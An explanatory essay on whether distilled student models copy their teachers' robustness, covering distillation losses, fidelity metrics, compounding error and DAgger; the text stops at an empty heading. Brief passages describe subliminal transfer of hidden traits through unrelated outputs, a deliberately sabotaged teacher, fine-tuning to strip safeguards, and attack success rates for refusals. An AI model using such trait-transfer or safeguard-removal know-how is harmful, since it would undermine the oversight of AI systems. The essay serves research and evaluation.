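# Does copying a model's outputs also copy its robustness?

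## What does cloning a model from its outputs copy, and what might it miss?

In knowledge distillation, developers run a finished machine-learning model, the teacher, on a collection of inputs, record its outputs, and train a second model, the student, to produce the same ones. The student is often, but not necessarily, much smaller, so it needs less computation to run. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named the technique. It built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had shown that a single small model can learn what a large group of models has learned. In an early trial on images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller network with plain training made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's outputs.

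So the student recovered most of the teacher's score, but it may not have copied the teacher's robustness. A robust model still works when the task runs long, or when someone alters the input or trains the model further. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure this part of reliability.

In tasks that involve a series of decisions, the same idea is called behavioural cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define it for an expert that acts for H steps, where H is the horizon. The learner has recorded runs, which list the situations the expert faced and the action it took in each. It picks the policy (a rule that turns a situation into an action) that best predicts those actions from a given set of policies. The simplest version minimises the share of steps on which the policy and the expert disagree. The definition applies to language models if the situation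 is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one).

Foster and colleagues do not assume that the expert being copied is any good. A student can closely match a bad teacher, so fidelity, which is how close the student's outputs are to the teacher's, differs from correctness.

### What the student has to match

How much a student can learn depends on how much of the teacher's output the developers can see. If they can see only text, they can train the student on sampled answers, but access to the model itself lets them use the probability it assigns to every possible next token. Hinton and colleagues thought such probabilities valuable because they show how the teacher tends to generalise. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but much less likely still to be mistaken for a carrot. To make such small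 probabilities count in training, they divide the network's raw scores by a "temperature" above 1 before converting them to probabilities, which makes the probabilities more even.

Write q(a) for the teacher's probability of token a and p(a) for the student's. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, split into two parts:

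H(q, p) = −Σ q(a) ln p(a) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The teacher's entropy, H(q) = −Σ q(a) ln q(a), measures how spread out its predictions are, and the student cannot change it. The rest of the cross-entropy is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(a) ln[q(a)/p(a)], which is zero only when the distributions are equal. Minimising the cross-entropy therefore minimises the divergence.

Suppose that the text so far is "The reading is" and that only three tokens can follow.

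| Next token | Teacher q | Student p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| high | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| unclear | 0.10 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The cross-entropy is 0.60 × 0.51 + 0.30 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 4.61, or about 1.05. The teacher's entropy is 0.90, so the KL divergence is 0.15. All of that divergence comes from "unclear", which the teacher produces one time in ten and the student almost never produces. A benchmark that checks only the most likely word would give both models the same score.

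Training on text alone makes this fault harder to find. If the recorded word is "normal", the student's loss is 0.51, the same as a perfect copy's. The fault shows up only when the sample happens to be "unclear", where the student's loss is 4.61 and a perfect copy's is 2.30. The average loss approaches the full cross-entropy over a great many samples, so the fault can be found from sampled text, but only slowly. If developers keep only the teacher's most likely text, "unclear" never enters the data and the fault can't be found this way. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), an early method for translation systems, comes close to this. It trains the student on the output of beam search, a procedure for finding a high-probability sentence.

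Models that reason before answering produce another kind of output to copy, the reasoning trace. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) describes training the student on the teacher's reasoning trace followed by its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) fine-tuned six existing models this way, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples. A trace gives the student many more tokens per problem to learn from, but matching that text does not show that the student's answer depends on the written steps as the teacher's did.

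### Whose text, and which starting weights

The losses above leave open which text comes before each prediction. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, combine two possibilities in one formula:

L = (1 − λ) · E[KL on fixed sequences] + λ · E[KL on the student's own sequences]

E is an average over sequences, and the KL divergence is an average over the positions in each sequence. With λ = 0 and sequences generated by the teacher, this is off-policy distillation, which includes behavioural cloning. With λ = 1, it is on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the sequences and the teacher supplies the target probabilities at each step.

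The difference matters once the student makes a mistake. Song and Zheng describe a student that gets an intermediate step of a mathematical solution wrong. The teacher's original solution no longer shows how to continue from there. On-policy training instead runs the teacher on the flawed beginning and trains the student on the continuation the teacher prefers. This helps only if the teacher can continue well from flawed beginnings, and Song and Zheng warn that a capable teacher can give misleading guidance after one.

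On-policy training also needs a student that already writes passable text, which is why Agarwal and colleagues began with fine-tuned students instead of random weights. A student that starts from random weights learns everything from copying, but a pretrained student already has abilities and habits from other data, and copying changes them without necessarily erasing them. All six DeepSeek students were pretrained, so if one of them turns out to be robust or fragile, the teacher may have had little to do with it.

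A student model can also pick up traits from outputs that seem unrelated to them. In subliminal learning, a teacher with a strong preference for cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on only those numbers acquires the same preference. Researchers disagree about how general this effect is. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed, and it disappears when training adjusts all the weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between small language models even when they had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order. It isn't obvious how to reconcile these results, and it seems unwise to rely much on either of them yet.

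### How to test for what a score leaves out

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses "stress test" to mean a check of a stated expectation about a model's behaviour on inputs designed for the purpose. The simplest stress test for a distilled model is to run it for more steps, which can reveal compounding error. A student that errs early may land in a situation that no teacher recording covers, err again there, and drift further.

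Another test changes the inputs. Some changes, such as noise in a photograph or a reworded question, aren't meant to cause trouble. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways of measuring their effect: average performance on a shifted set of inputs, or a comparison of the model's outputs on the same example before and after the change. Attackers can also change inputs to make the model misbehave. For classifiers, the standard measure is robust accuracy, the accuracy that remains when an attacker may alter each input within a set limit. For language models that should refuse dangerous requests, it is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests the model complies with.

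The remaining test, retuning, changes the model itself. Someone fine-tunes the finished student, perhaps for a harmless purpose or to remove a safeguard, and then checks whether it still has a property it had before. Two models that give identical answers before fine-tuning can behave differently after a few hundred steps of it.

### The retention assumption

Distillation papers mostly report how much of the main score the student kept. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that such reports lean on an unstated premise, the retention assumption. Let m be the main score, T the teacher, S the student, and cᵢ any capability that matters in use but that m does not measure, such as knowing when to decline a question. The assumption is:

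m(S) ≈ m(T) ⇒ cᵢ(S) ≈ cᵢ(T)

As a matter of logic the arrow fails, and Wang explains why by treating distillation as a lossy projection. Let Φ(M, x) be the list of everything relevant that one could observe about model M on input x: its answer, its confidence, its behaviour near the edge of a refusal, and so on. Training and evaluation use only some entries of the list. Let P be the operation that keeps those entries and drops the others. Distillation then aims for

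P Φ(S, x) ≈ P Φ(T, x)

on the inputs x in the training collection, and this does not imply Φ(S, x) ≈ Φ(T, x). A ball and an upright cylinder cast the same round shadow under a lamp directly overhead.

To measure what went missing, Wang picks one capability, a set of inputs D on which it matters, an observable sign φ of it, and a distance d between two values of that sign. The off-metric loss is the average distance over D:

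Δ(T, S; D) = E[ d(φ(T, x), φ(S, x)) ]

The worrying case is m(S) ≈ m(T) with Δ far above zero.

Δ measures how far apart the student and teacher are, not which is better, so a student that resists attacks better than its teacher also gets a large Δ. Wang grants that not all divergence is loss, and wants authors to sort their divergences into harmful, acceptable and intended. The argument shows that the main score can fail to reflect a student's other properties, but it doesn't show that this happens often, so the score might still be a decent guide to them in practice. Wang accepts that the score may be nearly enough for a narrow task with stable inputs and little at stake.

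Matching a teacher's recorded outputs may not be enough, in general, to copy its robustness. D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly in fields from medical imaging to language processing, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models scored about equally on ordinary held-out data but differed on stress tests. These experiments did not involve a teacher, but a student can vary in the same way wherever the teacher's recorded outputs do not constrain it.

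### Coverage, capacity and weights

A student can match its teacher on all the training data and still differ from it elsewhere. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out that on the interval from −1 to 1 the function y = |x| is identical to a triangle wave, which repeatedly rises and falls between 0 and 1. If a student trained on the outputs of |x| at every point in that interval learns the triangle wave, its training error is zero. But at x = 1.5 the teacher gives 1.5 and the student gives 0.5, and at x = 2 the teacher gives 2 and the student gives 0.

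This is a failure of coverage: the training inputs leave out the situations in which the property matters. A bigger student or more samples from the same interval would not have helped. However, a student can learn about some kinds of input that are missing from its training data. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the digits on which their student trained. At first it misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because the network's bias towards answering "3" was much too low. After they raised that bias, the student got 98.6 percent of the threes right, using what it had learned from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. But the bias had to be corrected after training, and they chose the correction by looking at test performance.

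A student can also be too small to represent its teacher, however good the data. Foster and colleagues, like most theorists of imitation, largely set this problem aside by assuming realizability, which means that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher exactly. Without realizability, the student can't match the teacher on every question. Suppose that a student cannot tell two kinds of question apart. The common kind makes up 99% of questions, and the teacher answers "yes" to these with probability 0.95. For the remaining 1%, that probability is 0.05. The student has to give both kinds the same probability of "yes", and the cross-entropy is lowest at the weighted mean, 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941. The student is then within one percentage point of the teacher on common questions, but answers "yes" to rare ones about nineteen times as often as the teacher does.

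The choice of loss affects where such errors fall. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q). In the three-token example, the penalty for nearly dropping "unclear" is 0.08 under reverse KL, compared with 0.15 under forward KL. Song and Zheng illustrate the difference with a teacher whose probabilities form two humps and a student that can form only one. Forward KL spreads the student over both humps and the gap between them, while reverse KL fits it to one hump. *MiniLLM* (2023) favours reverse KL for language models because weight in the gap means text that the teacher would hardly ever write. However, reverse KL makes the output less varied, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task. Forward and reverse KL lead to the same student only with enough capacity and perfect optimisation, which rarely occur in practice according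 to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026). Scaling studies reviewed by Song and Zheng also found that, past a certain point, a better teacher produced a worse student of the same size and training budget.

Finally, the property may lie in the weights and not show in the outputs until someone retrains the model. Lehman and Stanley give a clear example from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations, each drawn by a small network. They compared some of these networks with others trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures, which amounts to cloning from outputs. Then they retrained both on one patch of the image, for instance by opening and closing a skull's mouth thirty times, and checked the rest of the picture. The face stayed intact in the original network but decayed in the copy.

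The originals' robustness was not general, since every network degraded badly when the new target was an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull. Most of the targets also came from varying a weight in the original network, which could have favoured it, though its advantage persisted on targets made by an image-editing model. Copies trained to match the original's internal distances as well as its picture forgot less, so at least part of what the plain copies lacked was in the internals. These are tiny networks that draw pictures, so they are weak evidence about language models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, however, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report a related result in language models. Students that matched one teacher almost perfectly relearned an unwanted skill at different speeds, depending on their starting weights.

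## How is a copy compared with its original, and how much do equal scores hide?

Whether a student "matches" its teacher depends on what the evaluators compared. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of language models compressed by storing their weights less precisely, separates capability metrics, such as accuracy, from distance metrics, which compare one model's outputs with another's. Fidelity needs a distance metric, and three are common:

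- Top-answer agreement is the share of inputs on which both models rank the same answer highest.
- Average KL divergence takes every probability into account, not only the highest.
- The flip rate is the share of answers that change from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct.

The change in accuracy from teacher to student is the share of answers that flip from wrong to right minus the share that flip from right to wrong, while the flip rate is the sum of the two. If a student misses eight questions its teacher got right and correctly answers eight its teacher missed, the two have the same accuracy even though sixteen answers flipped.

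If two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, they can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20 questions, depending on how their errors overlap.

| Where the two models err | Different answers | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Same ten questions, same wrong answers | 0 | 0 |
| Same ten questions, different wrong answers | 10 | 0 |
| Unrelated questions (on average) | 18 to 19 | 18 |
| No question in common | 20 | 20 |

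High agreement is easy to overinterpret. The row for unrelated errors shows that two unrelated models would still agree on more than 80 of the 100 questions, because both are usually right.

KL divergence and agreement can also conflict. In the previous section's three-token example, the divergence was 0.15, though both models preferred the same word. If a teacher instead gives two words probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the student reverses them, the top answer changes at a divergence of only 0.0008. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured this relation on 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of language models. The share of changed top tokens grew as a power of the square root of the divergence, but the share at a given divergence depended on the text. On a set of mathematics word problems, where a few tokens accounted for most of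 the divergence, fewer top tokens changed than on ordinary prose with the same average KL. So one can't convert a reported KL figure into a number of changed decisions without knowing what text it was measured on.

A copy is also harder to score when the teacher samples its answers, because the teacher doesn't always give the same one. A teacher that answers "yes" with probability 0.8 will repeat its earlier answer only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) therefore divides the student's agreement with the recorded answers by the agreement that the teacher would reach on a second run. Under plain accuracy, a student that always says "yes" would score 80% against the teacher's 68%, despite having lost all of the teacher's variability. The study uses balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common actions equal weight and removes the student's advantage in this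 example.

### Why students fall short of their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured fidelity separately from generalisation (performance on unseen data of the same kind). In many of their experiments, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so a lack of capacity can't explain any mismatch between them, because the teacher's own weights would be a perfect solution. They trained the student on the teacher's probabilities, without the true labels.

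When trained on enough of its teacher's outputs, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images. Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Even with 50,000 artificial images added to its training set, a 56-layer network agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on fewer than 80% of test images.

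The student was nevertheless more accurate than the teacher when the training set was small, and as the researchers added images, its fidelity rose and its accuracy fell. A student can only outscore its teacher by failing to copy it. When the teacher was an ensemble that averaged the predictions of three networks, which made it considerably better than any single network, fidelity and accuracy rose together.

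Stanton and colleagues considered two main explanations for the poor match. The training images might not determine how the teacher behaves on other images (the coverage problem), or training might fail to match the teacher even on those images. More varied images helped only slightly. When the teacher was an ensemble of five models, the best way of altering the training images gave 86% agreement on test images, against 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature. Students also failed to match the teacher on their own training data. Under the heaviest alterations, a student with the teacher's architecture agreed with it on only about 60% of the images it was training on.

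To study the optimisation problem more closely, they used a simpler 20-layer network. The student matched its teacher on 79% of training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. They also tried starting the student part of the way along a line from random weights to the teacher's final weights. Training still settled on a poor match from a quarter of the way or less, but agreement jumped to nearly 100% from 37.5% of the way. A matching solution therefore existed, but ordinary training from a random start didn't find it. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference to test agreement, which stayed at 77%.

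These percentages come from image classifiers from 2021 and shouldn't be applied to pretrained language models, though a smaller experiment on classifying film reviews also showed low fidelity. Among students of ensembles, the one with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, meaning that its confidence came closest to its actual rate of correct answers, but it was not always the most accurate. A developer who picks a student by accuracy alone may therefore miss the best calibrated one.

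### How much comes from the teacher

Accurate models agree on many inputs even when neither has copied the other, so some of a student's agreement with its teacher doesn't come from copying. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models with 55%, 75% and 95% accuracy. The weakest can agree with the best on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. As a control, they distilled more students from an independent teacher. These often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did.

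Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) used such controls in a much larger study, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, with more than 4,000 trained models across images, audio and text. Their students minimise (1 − α) times the ordinary loss on true labels plus α times the KL divergence from the teacher, so α sets the teacher's weight. One control learns only from the true labels, with the data in a different order from the teacher's. The other keeps the two-part loss but replaces the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, which carry no information about the teacher but still discourage overconfidence. They conclude that knowledge has transferred only when the student resembles the teacher significantly more than both controls do on most of their similarity measures.

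The table gives results for one teacher per task, in percent. Disagreement is how often students with α = 0.9 differ from the teacher's top answer. The accuracies for the uniform target and for the student are the best over three values of α. In the ImageNet row, the student is smaller than the teacher.

| Task | Disagreement: no teacher | Disagreement: student | Accuracy: no teacher | Accuracy: uniform target | Accuracy: student |
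|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet photographs | 15.3 | 15.1 | 60.5 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| Same, teacher trained on altered images | 19.6 | 13.6 | 64.0 | 65.7 | 64.4 |
| Spoken commands | 14.4 | 11.4 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| Shakespeare, next character | 24.6 | 18.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| ImageNet photographs | 26.4 | 23.5 | 68.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 |

In the top row, copying the teacher changed the student's agreement with it by two images in a thousand. That teacher had fitted its training labels almost perfectly, so its outputs on those images added little information to the labels. Transfer was clearer where the teacher's training loss was higher, but it still removed only a fifth to a third of the disagreement on the altered-image, speech and Shakespeare tasks. A uniform target led to higher accuracy than a real teacher in three of the five rows and lower accuracy in the other two. An improved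 score after distillation is therefore weak evidence that the student has acquired anything specific to its teacher.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also split agreement by whether the teacher was right. On the Shakespeare task, distillation raised agreement by just over 2 percentage points where the teacher was right and by as much as 10 where it was wrong. They call this pattern negative asymmetric transfer and conclude that distillation passes on errors disproportionately. The measurement seems sound, but a perfect copy would show the same pattern, because independent models already share most correct answers. If a control agrees with the teacher on 90% of the teacher's correct answers and 50% of its errors, a perfect copy gains 10 points on the correct answers and 50 on the errors. The asymmetry does show that much of what a student gets specifically from its teacher consists of mistakes,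 but not that distillation transfers mistakes more readily than correct answers.

The loss function explains how a mistake gets through even when the true label is available. For a wrong answer k, the gradient with respect to the student's raw score is

p(k) − α q(k)

where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's. It reaches zero at p(k) = α q(k). If the teacher gives 0.6 to a wrong answer and 0.4 to the right one, a student with α = 0.9 is pulled towards 0.54 on the wrong answer and repeats the error. With α = 0.5 the pull is towards 0.30, and the right answer wins.

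An experiment with a sabotaged teacher gave similar results. The researchers trained a small character-level language model on Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha", then distilled it into students that were also trained on the correct text. On prompts that stopped after "th", the teacher wrote "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times. A model trained without the teacher wrote "tha" about 106 times. Students wrote it 106 times at α = 0.1, 199 at α = 0.5 and 436 at α = 0.9. Distillation from text alone, the usual case for language models, has no separate true label to counteract the teacher.

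### When the judges were people

Human preference is another way to compare a copy with its original, but it misled many people in 2023, when developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting near parity with it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. They showed crowd workers pairs of answers without saying which model wrote each. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

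On every benchmark of factual knowledge, general knowledge and programming, however, training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations left accuracy flat or lowered it. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before imitation and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The researchers suspect that the drop came partly from a mismatch between the conversational training data and the benchmark's format, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model forgot facts, but the model did not gain ChatGPT's factual knowledge.

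The imitation model had gained ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was a list 83% of the time, so the imitation model had almost no room to improve on this measure. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for the imitation model. Raters without expert knowledge had trouble separating style from content, and GPT-4's ratings as an automatic judge followed the same trends.

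In the same study, Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation did work on the task that the data covered. When they trained the model on 6,000 ChatGPT-generated examples resembling Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27, which closed 7 of the 11 points between the base model and ChatGPT.

Reasoning distillation later made use of this. The DeepSeek students described earlier trained on reasoning traces, which are directly relevant to the problems in reasoning benchmarks. The 2023 finding that imitation leaves benchmark scores flat applied to small sets of general chat and that year's base models, not to distillation in general. But training on data relevant to a benchmark also makes that benchmark less useful for detecting what a copy lacks. Wang suggests instead checking whether reasoning students verify their own work, how they behave on problems near the edge of their ability,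 and whether they can tell when a problem needs more computation.

### Designing a fair comparison

To compare robustness, evaluators should run the teacher and the student on the same stress inputs and count how often only the teacher is right and how often only the student is. Agreement on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of similar robustness. Distilled code models, for instance, can keep their accuracy and still diverge from the teacher when someone rewrites the code without changing what it does.

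Isolating the effect of imitation also requires a third model, of the student's size and trained on the same inputs without the teacher. Suppose a large teacher gets 70% of altered inputs right and its small student gets 55%. If the third model also gets 55%, the 15-point gap comes with the smaller size, and imitation made no difference. If it gets 62%, imitation lowered the student's score by 7 points. If it gets 45%, imitation raised the student's score by 10 points. Comparing only the teacher and student would show the same 15-point loss in all three cases. If the student was pretrained, the third model must start from the same pretrained weights, or the effect of pretraining will be mistaken for the effect of imitation.

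The right way to isolate one teacher's influence is to compare students of different teachers. *Imprinting* (2026) does this using versions of one model that differed in how willing they were to go along with harmful requests. Each version answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, and trained each student on one version's correct answers. The data contains no harmful requests or refusals, so any consistent difference in how the students handle harmful requests would have to come from the way their teachers wrote those correct answers.

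Measured fidelity also depends on whose text the student is continuing. Many measurements, including those on the 802 compressed models, give both models the same fixed text and compare their predictions for the next token. This method is precise and takes little compute, but it doesn't capture what happens after the student writes something the teacher would not have. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) measures fidelity on complete generated responses instead.

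Agents can be compared by having each model carry out whole tasks. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32-billion-parameter student trained on its recorded runs, using real software bugs. The student used every type of action the teacher used but spread its choices among them less evenly (its entropy was 0.41 bits lower). Successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use and failed runs shared 19.3%, which is slim support for the study's suggestion that imitating the teacher's procedure may help the student succeed.

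Finally, detecting rare failures takes many tests. If a model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures. A hundred tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, and it takes about 3,000 to lower the bound to one in a thousand. If a teacher fails once in 1,000 requests and its student once in 50, there is about a one in eight chance that neither fails in a test of 100 requests, and the two then look equally safe despite a twentyfold difference in failure rate. The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, so ten rewordings each of 30 requests may be worth little more than 30 tests if a model that fails on one wording tends to fail on the others. It covers only the kinds of input tested,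 not new kinds of attack.

### Reporting what was lost

Few distillation studies run all of these comparisons, and Wang's proposal is that authors should at least say which ones they left out. In a short Distillation Loss Statement, they would set down:

- what the student is for, and the main score behind the claim of success;
- the other capabilities that matter for that use, and the teacher signals meant to preserve them;
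- the stress inputs used to check those capabilities;
- the losses found, and any relevant ones not measured;
- which losses or deliberate changes the authors accept, and why;
- what users should conclude from the losses that remain.

For a coding agent, the main score might be the share of bugs fixed. The statement would then also cover recovery from failed attempts, and the checks would include unclear specifications and runs in which the student acts on its own. Wang sets no numerical thresholds, arguing that a gap in calibration may be harmless in a toy classifier but unacceptable in a medical assistant. This is reasonable, but it leaves authors free to choose capabilities on which their student happens to do well. The template also has no line for a same-size model trained without the teacher, so authors could complete it without finding out whether a loss came from imitation or from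 size.

Wang's evidence that such reporting is missing comes partly from a checklist of 50 papers, in which Wang notes whether each one mainly documents what students retain or makes some divergence visible. The checklist is weak evidence of how common the omission is. Wang wrote a position paper and describes the checklist as representative, not as a systematic meta-analysis, and it does not test the papers' findings. More than a dozen of the 50 papers are about neighbouring subjects, such as calibration, citation and the documentation of datasets, rather than distillation. The checklist shows that researchers have ways to measure many kinds of loss, but not what share of distillation papers fail to use them.

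## Do small copying errors grow over a long task?

A student's per-step error rate does not determine how well it will do over a whole task, because each action affects which situations it meets next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that mistakes can compound in this way and proved a bound on the lost reward that grows with the square of the number of steps. Later work has found conditions under which the loss grows more slowly or not at all, but a compressed student often does not meet them.

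### Where the square comes from

Suppose that a task has H steps, each worth between 0 and 1 unit of reward, and that the student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction ε of the steps in the teacher's own runs. Until its first disagreement, or slip, the student is in situations that the teacher could also have reached, so ε still applies. The chances of a slip over all H steps add up to Hε, so the probability of at least one is no more than that. After a slip, the student may be in a situation that no recording covers, where it could do anything. In the worst case it earns nothing more, which costs at most H units. So

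lost reward ≤ Hε × H = H²ε

One factor of H counts the opportunities to slip, and the other is the reward at stake.

For an error rate of 0.001 and a task of 1,000 steps, each worth one unit, the formula gives 1,000, which is the entire reward, so it's more useful to calculate the loss directly. If slips are independent and the student never recovers from one, it earns the reward for step t only if it has made no slips through step t, which has probability 0.999ᵗ. These probabilities add up to about 632 over the 1,000 steps, so the student loses about 368 units. A second student that loses only the reward for the step on which it slips would lose about 1 unit. Both students have the same error rate on the teacher's runs, so a test that only compares single steps on those runs could not distinguish them.

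| Steps | Each slip costs one step | Each slip costs at most 20 steps | No recovery after a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | up to 2 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | up to 20 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 10 | up to 200 | 9,001 |

Without recovery, going from 100 to 1,000 steps multiplies the loss by 75, close to the factor of 100 that quadratic growth would give. By 10,000 steps almost every run has failed, and beyond that point the loss can only grow in proportion to the number of steps.

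Slips don't have to be fatal for the loss to grow this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence from its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes is

H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

This formula applies if a slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip makes them right again. With the same error rate and length as before, it gives about 284 mistakes. The model would make about one mistake if someone corrected its output after every step.

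### DAgger and recoverability

Ross and Bagnell's own remedies trained the student on situations that it had helped to bring about. One of them needed a separate policy for every time step, which is impractical for long tasks. Ross and colleagues replaced them with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which produces a single policy:

1. Record the teacher's runs and train a student on them.
2. Let the student carry out the task, and record every situation it reaches.
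3. Ask the teacher which action it would take in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new student on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2 several times, then keep the student that does best in validation.

The teacher can share control with the student in step 2, because the first students' mistakes may lead to situations that later students will never see. But giving the student full control after the first round often worked best. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models.

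How much this helps depends on recoverability. Suppose that the student takes one wrong action and the teacher controls the rest of the run. Let u be the most reward that this one action can cost. If the student's error rate is ε on the situations it reaches itself, then

lost reward ≤ uHε

The proof starts with a run that the teacher controls throughout. The student then takes over the first step, then the first two, and so on until it controls all H. Each change hands over one more action, which adds at most u to the total loss, and nothing if the student and teacher agree on that action. Adding up the H changes gives the bound.

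u is small when the teacher can correct a mistake easily, such as a car drifting towards the edge of its lane. When recovery is impossible, as when the car has gone over a cliff, u may be as large as H, which makes the bound H²ε again. Because u is calculated as if the teacher takes over, a small u doesn't mean that a student trained only on the teacher's smooth runs can recover. Such a student may never have seen a correction and may be unable to make one.

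DAgger guarantees that after roughly uH rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of the students loses no more than uHε′ plus a constant. The term ε′ is the lowest average error that any one student of the chosen kind could reach on all the situations collected. It can be much higher than the error rate on the teacher's runs, because a small student may manage ordinary driving but lack the capacity to learn all the corrections too. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural network training generally lacks. DAgger nevertheless beat earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

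### Why log loss changes the result

The square-law bound takes the error rate as given, regardless of how the student was trained. Foster and colleagues analysed students trained specifically with log loss, which is −ln p for each recorded action, as in the earlier three-token example.

The probability of a complete run is a product. Some of its factors are the student's action probabilities, and the others describe how the task responds to each action, which doesn't depend on who is acting. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

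ln P(run) = Σ ln π(action | situation) + a term the student cannot change

So the student with the lowest total log loss over single steps is also the one that makes the recorded runs, taken whole, most probable. For such maximum-likelihood estimates, standard statistical results bound the squared Hellinger distance between the student's distribution over runs, P, and the teacher's, Q:

D² = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)²

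The sum covers every possible run, and D² lies between 0 and 1. If there are n recorded runs and a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the teacher's, then with high probability D² is at most about ln|Π|/n, a bound that does not include the horizon.

The step from D² to reward is short when the teacher is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation. Let q be the probability that the student would take every action in a given teacher run. Then D² is the average of 1 − √q, which is at least half the average of 1 − q, the chance that the student deviates somewhere. That chance is therefore at most 2D². A deviation can't cost more than R, the largest total reward a run can earn, so up to a constant factor

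lost reward ≤ R ln|Π| / n

This does not contradict the 1,000-step example, in which the student slips in 63% of runs. Complete recordings of the teacher would quickly expose such a student, because the chance that it matches every action in 20 independent runs is 0.368²⁰, or about two in a billion. If the teacher's own policy is among the candidates, training will almost certainly find a better one than this student's. The student is more likely to slip in a longer task, but each recorded run also contains more actions that can reveal the error during training.

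Foster and colleagues show that the horizon H can still matter through R or ln|Π|. R can be 1 if the task rewards only a correct final answer, or H if it rewards every step. If the student uses the same parameters at every step, ln|Π| need not grow with H, but if it has separate parameters for each step, drawn from a set Π₁, then ln|Π| = H ln|Π₁|.

| Reward | Shared parameters | Separate parameters for each step |
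|---|---|---|
| One unit for the whole task | ln\|Π\| / n | H ln\|Π₁\| / n |
| Up to one unit per step | H ln\|Π\| / n | H² ln\|Π₁\| / n |

Language models use the same weights for every token, so they belong in the middle column. The squared term remains only in the bottom right corner. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these assumptions, letting the student consult the teacher during its own runs cannot improve the worst case in general.

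The formula shows how the loss scales, but it can't predict how much a real student will lose. A network with 270 million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has ln|Π| of about 3 billion, so the bound would be too loose to be useful until developers had recorded billions of runs. Real students learn from far fewer, partly because they start from pretrained weights, an advantage this simple count ignores.

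### Teachers that sample their actions

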